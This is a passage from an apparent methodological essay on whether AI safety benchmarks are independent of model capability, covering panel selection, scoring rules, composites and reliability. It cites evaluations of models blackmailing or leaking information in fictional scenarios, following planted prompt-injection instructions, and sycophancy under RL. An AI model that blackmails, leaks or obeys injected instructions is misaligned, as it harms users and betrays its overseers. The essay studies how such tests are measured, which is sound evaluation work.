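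These figures treat models as independent draws from a wide population. Five panels from one author would normally share some models, which makes the results more alike and lowers the figures in the last column. But instead of drawing panels at random, an author who already has scores for all 26 models could use a short program to search the 657,800 possible panels of seven for the one with the lowest correlation.

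Perlitz and colleagues found that correlations between benchmarks varied across small random sets of models, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.25. They recommend at least ten models, preferably more, sampled at random from the whole range of models. Ten is too few for a 40% threshold, because a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.60 would still pass almost a quarter of the time. Random sampling is the more useful part of the advice because it stops a benchmark's author from choosing the models.

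Small panels also produce misleading reports of "no significant correlation". *FUSE* (2026), an evaluation of dangerous capabilities, ranked twelve models on knowledge, defense and the severity of harmful answers. Knowledge and defense had a correlation of 0.557, which was not significant in a permutation test. With twelve models, a correlation must reach about 0.57 to be significant. *FUSE* sensibly describes its measures as "non-redundant rather than independent".

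*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) also used twelve models. None of its comparisons between four agent benchmarks was significant after correction for the number of tests. This result is consistent with the benchmarks having nothing in common or overlapping a good deal.

A correlation can depend on a single model even when its confidence interval excludes zero. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared how models behaved under reinforcement learning with their results on existing tests, including one for sycophancy. In one training environment, the interval around the sycophancy correlation excluded zero, yet removing a single model could eliminate the association or reverse it. With data like these, an author could get a very different correlation by leaving out one model, perhaps because it was expensive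 to run.

### A sign reversal with 188 models

A large panel of models removes most of the sampling error but can still be biased. In the clearest example, Sha and Zhao found that the correlation between MATH (competition mathematics) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories) was −0.64 among 188 models but about +0.50 among all 4,576. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the 95% interval for the smaller panel runs from −0.71 to −0.54. However, the smaller panel over-represents well-known models.

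Sha and Zhao attribute most of the reversal to size. At least 161 of the 188 models have more than about 14 billion parameters, while the full leaderboard includes many small ones. Larger models tend to do better on both tests, which raises the correlation in any panel that mixes sizes. Using mostly large models is therefore another case of range restriction, in size rather than capability.

But range restriction on its own shrinks a correlation toward zero and would not make it strongly negative. Size also appears to explain only a small part of the reversal. In Sha and Zhao's figures, the correlation after controlling for parameter count was −0.625 among the 188 models and +0.32 among the 3,502 models, selected and others, whose size was available. Controlling for size narrowed the gap between the panels from about 1.14 to about 0.95. Sha and Zhao acknowledge that the correlation remains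 negative in the smaller panel and suggest that selection or training style may have contributed.

Models may become well known because they are good at something. Suppose a model gets attention if it is strong in either mathematics or story reasoning. Models weak in both are left out, and among the rest, those weak in one tend to be strong in the other. This creates a negative correlation even if the two skills are unrelated across models in general. A safety panel could have the same problem if its author included some models for their capability and others for their reputation for safety.

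Within the smaller panel, the correlation also varied with model size. It was −0.68 for models of 14 to 35 billion parameters and −0.30 for larger ones. Six of the leaderboard's fifteen pairs of tests had clearly negative correlations among the 188 models, but all fifteen correlations were positive in the full population.

Some correlations are harder to move. BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlated at 0.96 overall and at no less than 0.88 in any of the seven subpopulations that Sha and Zhao tried. When two tests rank models almost identically, an author can't change the correlation much by choosing different models. A safety benchmark with a moderate correlation is easier to move across the cutoff.

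### An audit that kept adding models

*Safety, or Just Capability?* gives a rare look at how correlations changed as one team added models to its panel. The team tested whether one agent-safety benchmark can stand in for another when a developer ranks models. It ran four benchmarks, with their official code and scorers, on up to 22 models that nine organisations released in 2024 and 2025. Two of the benchmarks were R-Judge and AgentHarm. The other two, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. To measure capability, the team gave the models the same 500 MMLU questions and 198 GPQA questions.

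Not every model finished every test. R-Judge had usable results from 21 models, AgentHarm from 19 and AgentDojo from only five, and 18 models completed all three of R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Such gaps can unintentionally narrow the range of capability among the models in the correlation. On InjecAgent, the share of valid answers ranged from 39% to 100% and had a correlation of 0.55 with capability, so dropping models with too many invalid answers would remove mostly weak ones.

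Across seven models, AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity (how often a model correctly clears harmless records) had a correlation of −0.64, which the researchers at first read as a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was only 0.02. By Fisher's approximation, two unrelated tests will show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, on 27% of seven-model panels, and the audit's random draws of seven gave almost the same figure, so chance is enough to explain the apparent trade-off. The value of 0.02 is also uncertain, since leaving out a single organisation shifted it to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which one was left out.

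The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 on the first nine models to 0.16 on twenty, and luck is a less convincing explanation for this drop. If the true correlation were 0.16, fewer than one in a hundred random nine-model panels would reach 0.85. The first nine models probably differed systematically from the later ones, although the researchers were tracking many correlations, and the largest change would have stood out even if it arose by chance. Either way, the measure would have failed the 40% criterion badly on the first panel and passed it easily on the second.

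The researchers say they added newer models in two batches in July 2026. They wanted to recheck a third result, in which more capable models had seemed less safe in fictional scenarios that gave them a chance to blackmail someone or leak information.

| Models | Number | Correlation between capability and safety in these scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Original panel | 21 | −0.45 |
| First batch | 6 | +0.54 |
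| Second batch | 13 | +0.01 |
| All models | 40 | −0.16 |

The audit's headline figure for the original panel is −0.44, and the small difference comes from rescaling capability across the larger panel. The change from −0.44 to −0.16 is +0.27 when calculated from the unrounded values, with a 95% interval from −0.25 to +0.78. The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish that the relationship weakened. The researchers also drew groups of 21 models from the larger pool with the same mix of organisations as the original panel. These groups had a median correlation of −0.17, so the mix of organisations does not explain the original value. Newer models may behave differently, but the audit does not establish that.

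The researchers disclose that they planned the second batch after seeing results from the first. Before collecting the second batch's results, they wrote down a prediction and technical rules for excluding models. An author without such rules could keep adding models and stop as soon as the correlation falls below 0.40. If the author first checks at seven models, a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.60 has a 30% chance of measuring below 0.40, and each further check raises the overall chance of getting such a result.

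Adding models does not always bring a correlation closer to zero. The correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability was 0.08 on 21 models and 0.34 on 41, though the interval for the change again included zero.

Large differences between correlations can still show up on a small panel. In the original panel, capability correlated at +0.60 with success on customer service tasks and at −0.41 with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios. The safety correlation was the lower of the two in every random draw of ten models. The researchers did not run the customer service tasks on the newer models, so nobody knows whether the difference would hold on the expanded panel.

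The audit also shows a problem with calculating correlations within one family of models, as the researcher on the forum suggested. Within six organisations that each contributed between four and eight models, the correlation between capability and safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios ranged from −1.00 for Mistral to +0.71 for Anthropic. Three of the six had only four models. With four models, a perfect rank correlation, positive or negative, occurs by chance one time in twelve, so there was about a 23% chance of at least one among the three. Staying within a family removes many differences in training, but it usually leaves too few models to estimate the correlation, and an author could choose the family that gives the most convenient answer.

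### Comparing models of equal capability

A narrow range of capability is the right choice for some questions. Someone choosing between three leading models doesn't need a correlation that depends on models a hundredth of their size. In the variance model, reducing the panel's spread in capability to 30% of the usual raises the benchmark's correlation with the target property from 0.40 to 0.62, because capability no longer outweighs the other differences. The benchmark is then a better guide to which models on the panel are safer.

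In the larger panel in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, three models had nearly the same capability score, well above the panel's average, but very different safety scores in the blackmail and leaking scenarios: 0.99 for OpenAI's o3-mini, 0.70 for Grok-4.3 and 0.19 for DeepSeek-V3. General knowledge cannot explain a gap that large, though some other skill might.

Researchers who test a safety technique can go further and apply it to a single model, so that the versions they compare differ little in capability. Ren and colleagues think the Brier score, which measures how close a model's stated probabilities come to the right answers, may isolate calibration effectively when comparing calibration techniques on one model. Across their chat models, however, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so whether the score mainly measures calibration or capability can depend on which models are compared.

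So an author who tests equally capable models can say that those models differ in safety, but needs models of varying capability to claim that the benchmark is independent of capability in general. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether agents under pressure will use forbidden tools, makes this broader kind of claim. It describes safety as largely decoupled from capability, citing a correlation of about 0.10 with ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

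The benchmark's design gives some independent support. In each scenario the permitted tool always returns an error and the forbidden one works without any input, so misbehaving takes little skill. The correlation gives less support. LMArena ratings are an imperfect index of capability, and their capability correlation was only 62.1% among the chat models in Ren and colleagues' study. With a dozen models, a correlation of 0.10 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.50 to 0.64. If the models were all close to the frontier, even a strong relationship with capability could produce a correlation that weak.

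## Changing the scoring rule, the answer format or the mix of tests

After choosing the items and the models, an author still has to turn responses into a score. Two defensible scoring rules can give very different capability correlations for the same responses. The answer format and the choice of tests to average can also change the correlation.

### Two scores for calibration

Ren and colleagues measured calibration with two formulas. Across their chat models answering MMLU questions, *root-mean-square calibration error* had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy, while the *Brier score* had a 95.5% correlation. For image classifiers, the correlations were 15.2% and 98.5%.

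A little algebra explains the gap. Suppose a model gives some of its answers with confidence *c*, and a share *p* of those answers is right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For these answers it comes to

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $(c-p)^2$ measures calibration and is zero when the model's confidence equals its success rate. Averaging it over all answers and taking the square root gives the root-mean-square calibration error. The other term, $p(1-p)$, is called *refinement*. It shrinks as accuracy rises if the model is usually right.

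A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has no calibration error, and neither does a model that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. But their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, where lower is better. Someone who read the Brier score as a measure of calibration would conclude that the second model is better calibrated, when the difference comes entirely from accuracy.

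Dropping the refinement term is therefore a principled way to lower the correlation, because it removes the part of the score that falls outside the definition of calibration. Unlike subtracting a fitted line, it doesn't force the correlation to zero. Ren and colleagues recommend calibration error for this reason. Calibration error also differed between kinds of model, and was on average 11.5% higher for chat models than for base models.

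### Stating the same confidence every time

A model that is right 70% of the time can get a perfect score on calibration error by stating 70% confidence on every item, although that confidence doesn't show which answers to check. A fixed response like this, which requires no judgement, is called a *degenerate policy*.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2024) tried this on an image classifier with 85% accuracy. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 photographs and used that figure as its confidence for each of 40,000 others. Expected calibration error, which averages the absolute gaps instead of the squared ones, fell from 9.42 to 0.18 percentage points. The best standard correction they tried lowered it only to 2.59. Accuracy stayed the same, but the Brier score worsened from 0.227 to 0.275.

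So the Brier score, which is closely correlated with capability, exposes a trick that calibration error misses. Chidambaram and Ge advise reporting both kinds of measure. They list several widely cited papers that reported only accuracy and versions of calibration error, which together cannot reveal the trick.

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that replacing every prediction with the average prediction never increases the measured error on earlier calibration measures. It introduces a new measure on which honest probabilities have the lowest expected error. This removes the incentive to flatten predictions, but a model that always states its true average accuracy is still calibrated, so its error will also approach zero on a long test.

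To catch a constant answer, an author needs to measure whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A constant answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports AUROC beside calibration error for this reason.

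Current models sometimes come close to the constant policy without anyone intending it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging authors' ages from their writing. The models' average stated confidence ranged from 62% to 88%, but within each model, confidence was only weakly related to correctness. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when right, with a correlation of 0.12, and three models were significantly more confident when wrong. This was one unusual task, so models may do better on others.

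Constant confidence can also restore the correlation with capability. If a model is about 95% confident of everything, its calibration error is roughly 95% minus its accuracy, so every gain in accuracy reduces it. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard academic questions, reports calibration error beside accuracy. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reported accuracies on it were then all below 30%, and most calibration errors were above 70%. Models that were nearly certain of every answer would produce figures like these.

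*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later repaired many faulty questions in the same test. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 percentage points of accuracy on average. If a model is nearly certain of every answer, such a gain lowers its calibration error by about the same amount, even though the model has not changed. An author could not assume that the 20.1% correlation measured on MMLU would hold on a test like this.

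The Brier score's correlation depends on the test too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to score 15 frontier models on 200 private questions, and the most accurate model did not have the best score. Some of the questions had unknowable answers, so greater knowledge could not help with them. Testing only frontier models also probably narrowed the differences in accuracy.

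### Which mistakes count

R-Judge, the test built on records of agents' actions, allows a similar choice of scoring rule. Its official score is F1, the harmonic mean of *precision*, the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and *recall*, the share of unsafe records that the model flags. An author could instead report *specificity*, the share of harmless records that the model labels safe.

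In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, R-Judge's F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU across 20 models, while its specificity had a correlation of 0.16. With GPQA, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.07. An author could take R-Judge from failing the 40% threshold to passing it easily by changing one line of the scoring code to report specificity instead of F1.

Both scores are open to degenerate policies. A model that always answers "benign" has perfect specificity. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so that

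$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

R-Judge labels 301 of its 571 records unsafe, so π is 0.527 and this F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The table compares the two policies with three real models. The recall of all three models and the F1 scores of Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 are calculated from the audit's published figures.

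| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Always "benign" | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Correlation with MMLU, 20 models | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Llama-3.1-8B labeled almost every record unsafe and still matched o3-mini on F1. On balanced accuracy, o3-mini scores well ahead of Llama-3.1-8B, and a policy of labeling every record safe, or every record unsafe, scores 0.50. But balanced accuracy correlates at 0.71 with MMLU, so the metric that best resists these degenerate policies fails the decorrelation criterion.

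A likely explanation is that models differ in how readily they raise an alarm. Among equally skilled models, those that raise alarms more readily have higher recall and lower specificity. Each score therefore reflects both skill and this tendency, which acts like the style term in the variance model and weakens the score's correlation with capability. Balanced accuracy averages recall and specificity, so the effect of the tendency largely cancels out.

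The audit's other results fit this explanation. After adjustment for general knowledge, R-Judge's correlation with safety in the blackmail and leaking scenarios was +0.41 when R-Judge was scored by specificity and −0.46 when it was scored by recall. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

Specificity is still worth reporting, because a monitor that flags everything is useless. But specificity alone is a misleading measure of whether models recognise danger.

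An author also has to decide how to score responses that the scorer cannot read. On InjecAgent, the test of planted instructions, Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid response on 116 of 300 items. Its resistance rate is 32% if invalid responses are left out, 74% if they count as safe and 12% if they count as successful attacks. For o3-mini, which always gave a valid response, the rate is 87% under all three rules.

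The audit publishes InjecAgent results under all three rules. For the 18 models in its main comparison, the rank correlations between those results and the GPQA scores that the models' providers published are as follows.

| Treatment of invalid responses | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|
| Count as successful attacks | 0.56 |
| Leave out | 0.30 |
| Count as safe | 0.23 |

Each rule is defensible, because an agent that produces gibberish does no harm but has not resisted anything either. Counting invalid responses as safe raises the scores of weak models most, which hides some of the relationship between safety scores and capability.

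### Answer format

The same question can test somewhat different things depending on how a model has to answer it. The broadest evidence comes from *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, which covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. The paper labels each benchmark with a concept, such as refusal or reasoning, and drops eight that gave unreliable rankings. It then correlates the model rankings from each pair of the remaining benchmarks.

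Shared format predicted agreement between rankings better than shared concept did, as the coefficients given earlier show. The three formats were multiple choice, free response checked against an exact answer, and free response graded by a language model.

SG-Bench tests refusal in more than one format. Its multiple-choice version ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response tests of refusal. That version's scores had a correlation of 0.50 with scores on reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. But an analysis of individual items suggested that the two tests measure separate traits, so the correlation may overstate how much they have in common.

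These results suggest that an author could lower a safety benchmark's capability correlation by choosing a format unlike that of the capability tests, although the study did not test this directly. Most of the twelve tests behind Ren and colleagues' capability score are multiple choice, and none needs a language model as grader. Suppose skill at multiple choice accounts for 15% of the variance in both the capability score and a multiple-choice safety benchmark. That skill adds 0.15 to their correlation. If capability itself adds another 0.40, the correlation is 0.55, and switching the safety benchmark to free response could lower it to 0.40.

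That change alone could be an improvement, because skill at multiple choice is not part of the safety property. But if the new format makes scores depend on another irrelevant trait, such as a writing style that the grader favours, the correlation would fall further and the benchmark would become a worse measure of safety.

Changing the answer format does not guarantee a low correlation. MT-Bench and LMArena both score free responses, yet their capability correlations among chat models were 78.7% and 62.1%.

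Direct comparisons of formats have had mixed results. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models the same six medical cases as multiple choice and as free response. Of the 42 pass-or-fail verdicts, 16 differed between the formats, with ten favouring free response and six favouring multiple choice. Some verdicts might also have changed if the same format had been repeated. Repetition alone is unlikely to explain the results for one spinal case, which only one model passed as multiple choice and all seven passed as free response.

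*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) also found that several models' rankings changed significantly with free responses. It reports that models can often answer multiple-choice questions from popular benchmarks from the options alone. By contrast, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two formats on 850 pairs of results and found identical model rankings. Format probably matters less when the questions test recall of plain facts and the models differ clearly.

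Strict rules about the form of an answer can make scores unrelated to ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, four of the eight discarded benchmarks ranked models by how well they complied with an output format. The instructions for one of the four, bAbI, required a one-word answer, but 52 of its 1,000 items needed two words, such as "west north". On those items, 47 of the models scored zero. The researchers noticed the problem by comparing their rankings with published ones, which isn't possible for a new benchmark.

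### Composites that cancel capability

An author can also combine a test on which capable models do well with one on which they do badly. ETHICS, which tests moral norms, and the biosecurity part of WMDP, which rewards a lack of hazardous knowledge, are a suitable pair. Ren and colleagues (2024) found that their correlations with capabilities were 82.2% and −87.5%, respectively.

Rescale both sets of scores to have the same variance, and call their correlations with capability $r_A$ and $r_B$ and their correlation with each other $r_{AB}$. The correlation between capability and their average is then

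$$r = \frac{r_A + r_B}{\sqrt{2 + 2r_{AB}}}$$

If capability is the only thing that connects the two tests, $r_{AB}$ is the product of $r_A$ and $r_B$, or −0.72. The result is

$$r = \frac{0.822 - 0.875}{\sqrt{2 - 1.44}} \approx -0.07$$

Both tests depend heavily on capability, but their average easily passes the 40% threshold. Giving ETHICS about 52% of the weight would bring the correlation to zero.

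The calculation treats Ren and colleagues' rank correlations as linear ones. The assumption about what connects the tests matters less than how the scores are scaled. Even with an $r_{AB}$ of −0.9, the composite's correlation would be only −0.12. If an author averaged raw scores, and ETHICS scores were spread one and a half times as widely as WMDP scores, the correlation would be 0.34, which still passes.

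Adding reversed WMDP scores to ETHICS scores amounts to subtracting a capability test, because WMDP is a knowledge test whose unreversed scores closely follow capability. The resulting composite mostly reflects the peculiarities of the two tests and their errors. If each test had a reliability of 0.95, the composite's would be about 0.82.

The composite would also be hard to use, because a weak model that knows little about either morality or pathogens could get the same score as a strong model that knows a great deal about both. A developer deciding whether to release the strong model could not tell from the average how much hazardous knowledge it has.

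Some benchmarks contain parts with opposite capability correlations for good reason. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions, where the correct response is that the passage doesn't contain the answer, and others where it does. Ren and colleagues measured capability correlations of −37.3% for the ambiguous part and 76.8% for the other. Under the same assumptions as before, an equal mix would have a correlation of about 33%. But a model that always replied "not answerable" would get a perfect score on the ambiguous questions, so both parts are needed to detect this behavior. Publishing the two scores separately would still expose such a model and would show both correlations.

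The Risk Index, introduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, is a public example of a mixed composite. It averages six tests, including MASK, MACHIAVELLI, refusal of dual-use virology questions, and miscalibration on Humanity's Last Exam. These tests probably correlate with capability in different directions. Honesty on MASK fell as training compute rose, while a model that is nearly certain of every answer becomes less miscalibrated as its accuracy improves.

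There is no evidence that the Center chose the tests so that their correlations with capability would cancel out, and the newsletter makes no claim about the index's overall correlation with capability. When the index launched, Claude Opus 4.5 ranked as the safest model, and Gemini 3 Pro, which led on most capability tests, ranked ninth. If someone reported a low correlation for the index, readers would need the correlation for each of the six tests to know whether the tests were unrelated to capability or their correlations had cancelled out.

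### Negative and curved relationships

A strong negative correlation, such as WMDP's, means as much dependence on capability as a strong positive one. Squaring the correlations shows that capability accounts for 68% of the variance in ETHICS scores and 77% in WMDP scores. Reversing either test's scale would change the sign of its correlation but not these percentages. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* therefore ignores the sign of each correlation when testing whether benchmarks measure distinct concepts.

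An author who applies the rule "below 40%" literally can pass a benchmark with a correlation of −87.5%. Ren and colleagues also use "low" loosely, applying it to correlations of −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI and −66.8% for sycophancy. A strong negative correlation may still be important, because it can mean that a danger grows as models improve.

A correlation can also be zero when the relationship is strong but changes direction. Suppose weak models improve quickly at recognising moral norms and then reach a ceiling, while hazardous knowledge becomes a problem only in strong models. Five hypothetical models might score as follows.

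| Capability | Moral recognition | Lack of hazardous knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 70 | 55 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| 3 | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 65 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 55 |

The average's linear and rank correlations with capability are both exactly zero because the rise and the fall cancel, even though anyone who knew a model's capability could predict its average perfectly.

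Single scores can behave in the same way. If a model states its confidence only in the answer it gives, and that confidence is always its true average accuracy $p$, its Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at 10% accuracy, 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 again at 90%. If such models were spread symmetrically around 50% accuracy, the Brier score would have no correlation with accuracy, although accuracy would determine it completely. An author could produce this result by adjusting the difficulty of the questions. A scatter plot of score against capability would show the curve if the panel had enough models.

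## Tests of whether a low-correlation benchmark measures safety

When a benchmark correlates weakly with capability, something other than capability usually explains most of the differences between models' scores. That could be the target property, a habit such as refusing readily, or chance. To show that it is the target property, an author needs evidence that the scores are repeatable, agree with other tests of the same property, and change when someone deliberately makes a model safer or less safe. A benchmark can pass all these checks and still measure refusal style, so the author also needs to find out which traits explain the differences that capability doesn't.

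### Repeat runs and split halves

The simplest check of reliability is to run the same models on the same items twice and correlate the two sets of scores. A narrower version repeats only the grading. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of safety in conversations that include images, had a language-model judge score the same saved answers three times. The scores barely changed, which shows that the judge was consistent but not how much the models' answers would vary from run to run.

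Rerunning a test reduces only the error that differs between runs. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this limit on a code benchmark, where repeated attempts at the same problem had correlations between 0.59 and 0.95. At 0.59, reruns could remove at most 41% of the variance in scores, and at 0.95 only 5%. The remaining variance depends on which problems the benchmark contains.

Splitting the items covers that second source of error. The author divides the items at random into two halves, scores every model on each half, and correlates the two lists. Because each half is shorter than the full test, it is noisier, and the Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this. If the halves correlate at *r*, the estimated reliability of the full test is

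$$\frac{2r}{1+r}$$

*Safety, or Just Capability?* reports a reliability of 0.96 for AgentHarm, calculated from two halves of the test that correlated at 0.93. But when the test's 44 behaviours were resampled, a model in the top quarter stayed there only 79% of the time, so high reliability for the whole ranking still leaves some doubt about where individual models belong.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, ran models ten times each through a set of Norwegian safety scenarios. For models with their safety training intact, a single run's score on a scenario differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points out of 100, and the average of nine runs differed by only 0.9. But the nine-run average had to be close, because its runs were among the ten. If the runs are independent, the 8.3-point difference implies that a ten-run average is typically about 2.8 points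 from the long-run average. Averaging over scenarios would reduce the error further.

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Once an author knows a benchmark's reliability, Charles Spearman's correction estimates what its capability correlation would be without random error. The observed correlation is divided by the square root of the two scores' reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{SC}}{\sqrt{\text{rel}_S \times \text{rel}_C}}$$

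In the variance model, adding random error to a benchmark lowered its correlation with capability to 0.36. The two halves of that benchmark would correlate at only 0.09, giving a reliability of 0.16. If the capability score has no error, the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.36/√0.16, or about 0.9. The added error had hidden that the benchmark measures mostly capability.

| Version of the benchmark | Observed correlation with capability | Reliability | Corrected correlation |
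|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Less dependence on capability | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Added error | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.89 |
| Added style trait | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The honest redesign (second row) fails the 40% threshold after correction, even though its error-free score would correlate at 0.89 with the target property. The old threshold is therefore stricter when applied to corrected figures, and an author should report both corrected and uncorrected figures.

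Low reliability also limits how strongly a benchmark can correlate with any other measure. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on using language models in psychology, gives the example of a test with a reliability of 0.40, which can correlate at no more than about 0.63 with anything else. By the same rule, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.16 cannot correlate above 0.40 with capability, apart from sampling error. A less reliable benchmark would therefore pass the threshold on a large panel, whatever it measured.

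The formula can also predict how much noise will lower a measured correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changes a model's accuracy on each question. On MMLU-Pro, the reliability of these measurements was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so a true correlation of 0.30 between two models would be measured as at least 0.22.

On a small panel, the correction can give impossible values. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.36 has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.65. Dividing both ends by 0.4 gives −0.08 to 1.64, but no correlation can exceed 1. A result like this means the benchmark is too noisy to judge and needs more items or better grading.

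An author can also game the correction by overstating reliability. If the noisy benchmark's author repeats only the grading and reports a reliability of 0.95, the corrected correlation is 0.37 instead of 0.89. The reliability estimate has to account for variation in the models' answers and the choice of items, as well as in the judge's grading.

Reliability checks cannot catch the problem in the last row of the table, a reliable measure with doubtful meaning. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) is a real example. Models' scores on its questionnaire had split-half reliabilities of at least 0.927 and correlated at 0.965 or more across runs, yet its title reports a gap between the models' self-reports and their behavior. The paper also cautions that stable scores for the same 25 models do not establish that its scales would work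 on new ones.

### Agreement with other tests of the same property

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed checking a test with a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods, and correlate all the results. Tests of the same property should agree even when their methods differ, which is called *convergent validity*. Tests of different properties should agree less, even when they share a method, which is part of *discriminant validity*.

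Suppose there are two sets of safety benchmarks. In the first, the property each benchmark is meant to measure accounts for 50% of the variance in scores, the answer format for 20% and error for 30%. In the second, the shares are 10%, 60% and 30% respectively. In both sets, properties and formats are independent of one another and of capability.

| Pair of tests | Scores reflect mostly the property | Scores reflect mostly the format |
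|---|---|---|
| The same test, repeated | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Same property, different format | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Different property, same format | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Different property, different format | 0 | 0 |

Both sets have the same reliability and no correlation with capability. Only the two middle rows reveal which set measures what its authors intended.

Existing benchmarks rarely form a complete grid, so *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* adapted the method by comparing benchmarks that its researchers had labelled with the same concept. Benchmarks for refusal, bias and unsafe-content detection often correlated only weakly, and many pairs had correlations near or below zero.

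They also predicted models' answers to individual items in two ways, giving each model either a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair or a separate ability for each. Separate abilities improved the predictions' AUROC by 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same concept and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks. For refusal paired with over-refusal, the gain was 0.062. These gains are modest, but they support the finding that a shared label is weaker evidence of a shared ability for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks.

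Good tests of a safety concept may agree only weakly if the concept combines separate properties. The paper compares safety concepts to the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs of health that need not rise and fall together. Leaking private data and producing insults may both be unsafe without having a common cause. Developers can fairly defend a benchmark this way, but the same defence could be used for a worthless one. It is more convincing if they say beforehand which tests should agree and which should not.

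The results for bias show how much a test's design can matter. The researchers found that a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark agreed better than two gender tests from different benchmarks. If gender bias and racial bias were separate traits, the two gender tests should have agreed better.

The researchers checked whether individual benchmarks' scores correlated more strongly with tests of another concept than with tests of their own. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The difference was 0.15 (interval 0.07 to 0.23). OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, correlated much more strongly with its own concept than with any capability concept. The researchers have released their data, so a benchmark author could run a new benchmark on some of the same models and repeat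 the comparison with little work.

Agreement between a new benchmark and other safety tests is evidence that it measures safety only if the agreement is stronger than a shared dependence on capability would produce. An author could also inflate the agreement by comparing the benchmark only with one that uses similar prompts and the same grader. The best evidence comes from tests that differ in design and still agree after adjustment for capability.

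### AgentHarm and resistance to jailbreaks

AgentHarm agrees with a separate jailbreak test (partial correlation +0.72), which is some of the better evidence of this kind. AgentHarm scores what an agent does with tools over several steps, while the jailbreak test scores written answers to forbidden requests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* compared three agent-safety benchmarks with this test and two other outcomes, adjusting for MMLU and GPQA.

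| Outcome | AgentHarm | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists jailbreaks | +0.72 | −0.11 | +0.21 |
| Avoids blackmail and leaking | +0.13 | +0.37 | +0.28 |
| Completes customer service tasks | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.16 |

In the AgentHarm column, agreement is strong with a test of a similar property and weak with the others, which is the pattern Campbell and Fiske would look for. Randomly shuffling the adjusted scores produced a correlation as strong as +0.72 about once in 2,000 tries.

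That test treats the 19 models as independent. Resampling developers instead gives an interval of 0.17 to 0.97, which ranges from slight to almost perfect agreement. The weak correlations are also uncertain. The interval for AgentHarm and customer service is −0.79 to +0.23. With 18 models, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or stronger, and they say that failing to detect one does not establish discriminant validity.

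The two tests also overlap. Seven language models given neutral descriptions of the tests all classed both as "harm blocking", though the researchers had written the categories after seeing the results. The +0.72 correlation therefore supports AgentHarm as a measure of resistance to harmful requests, but is little evidence of whether an agent is safe in other ways.

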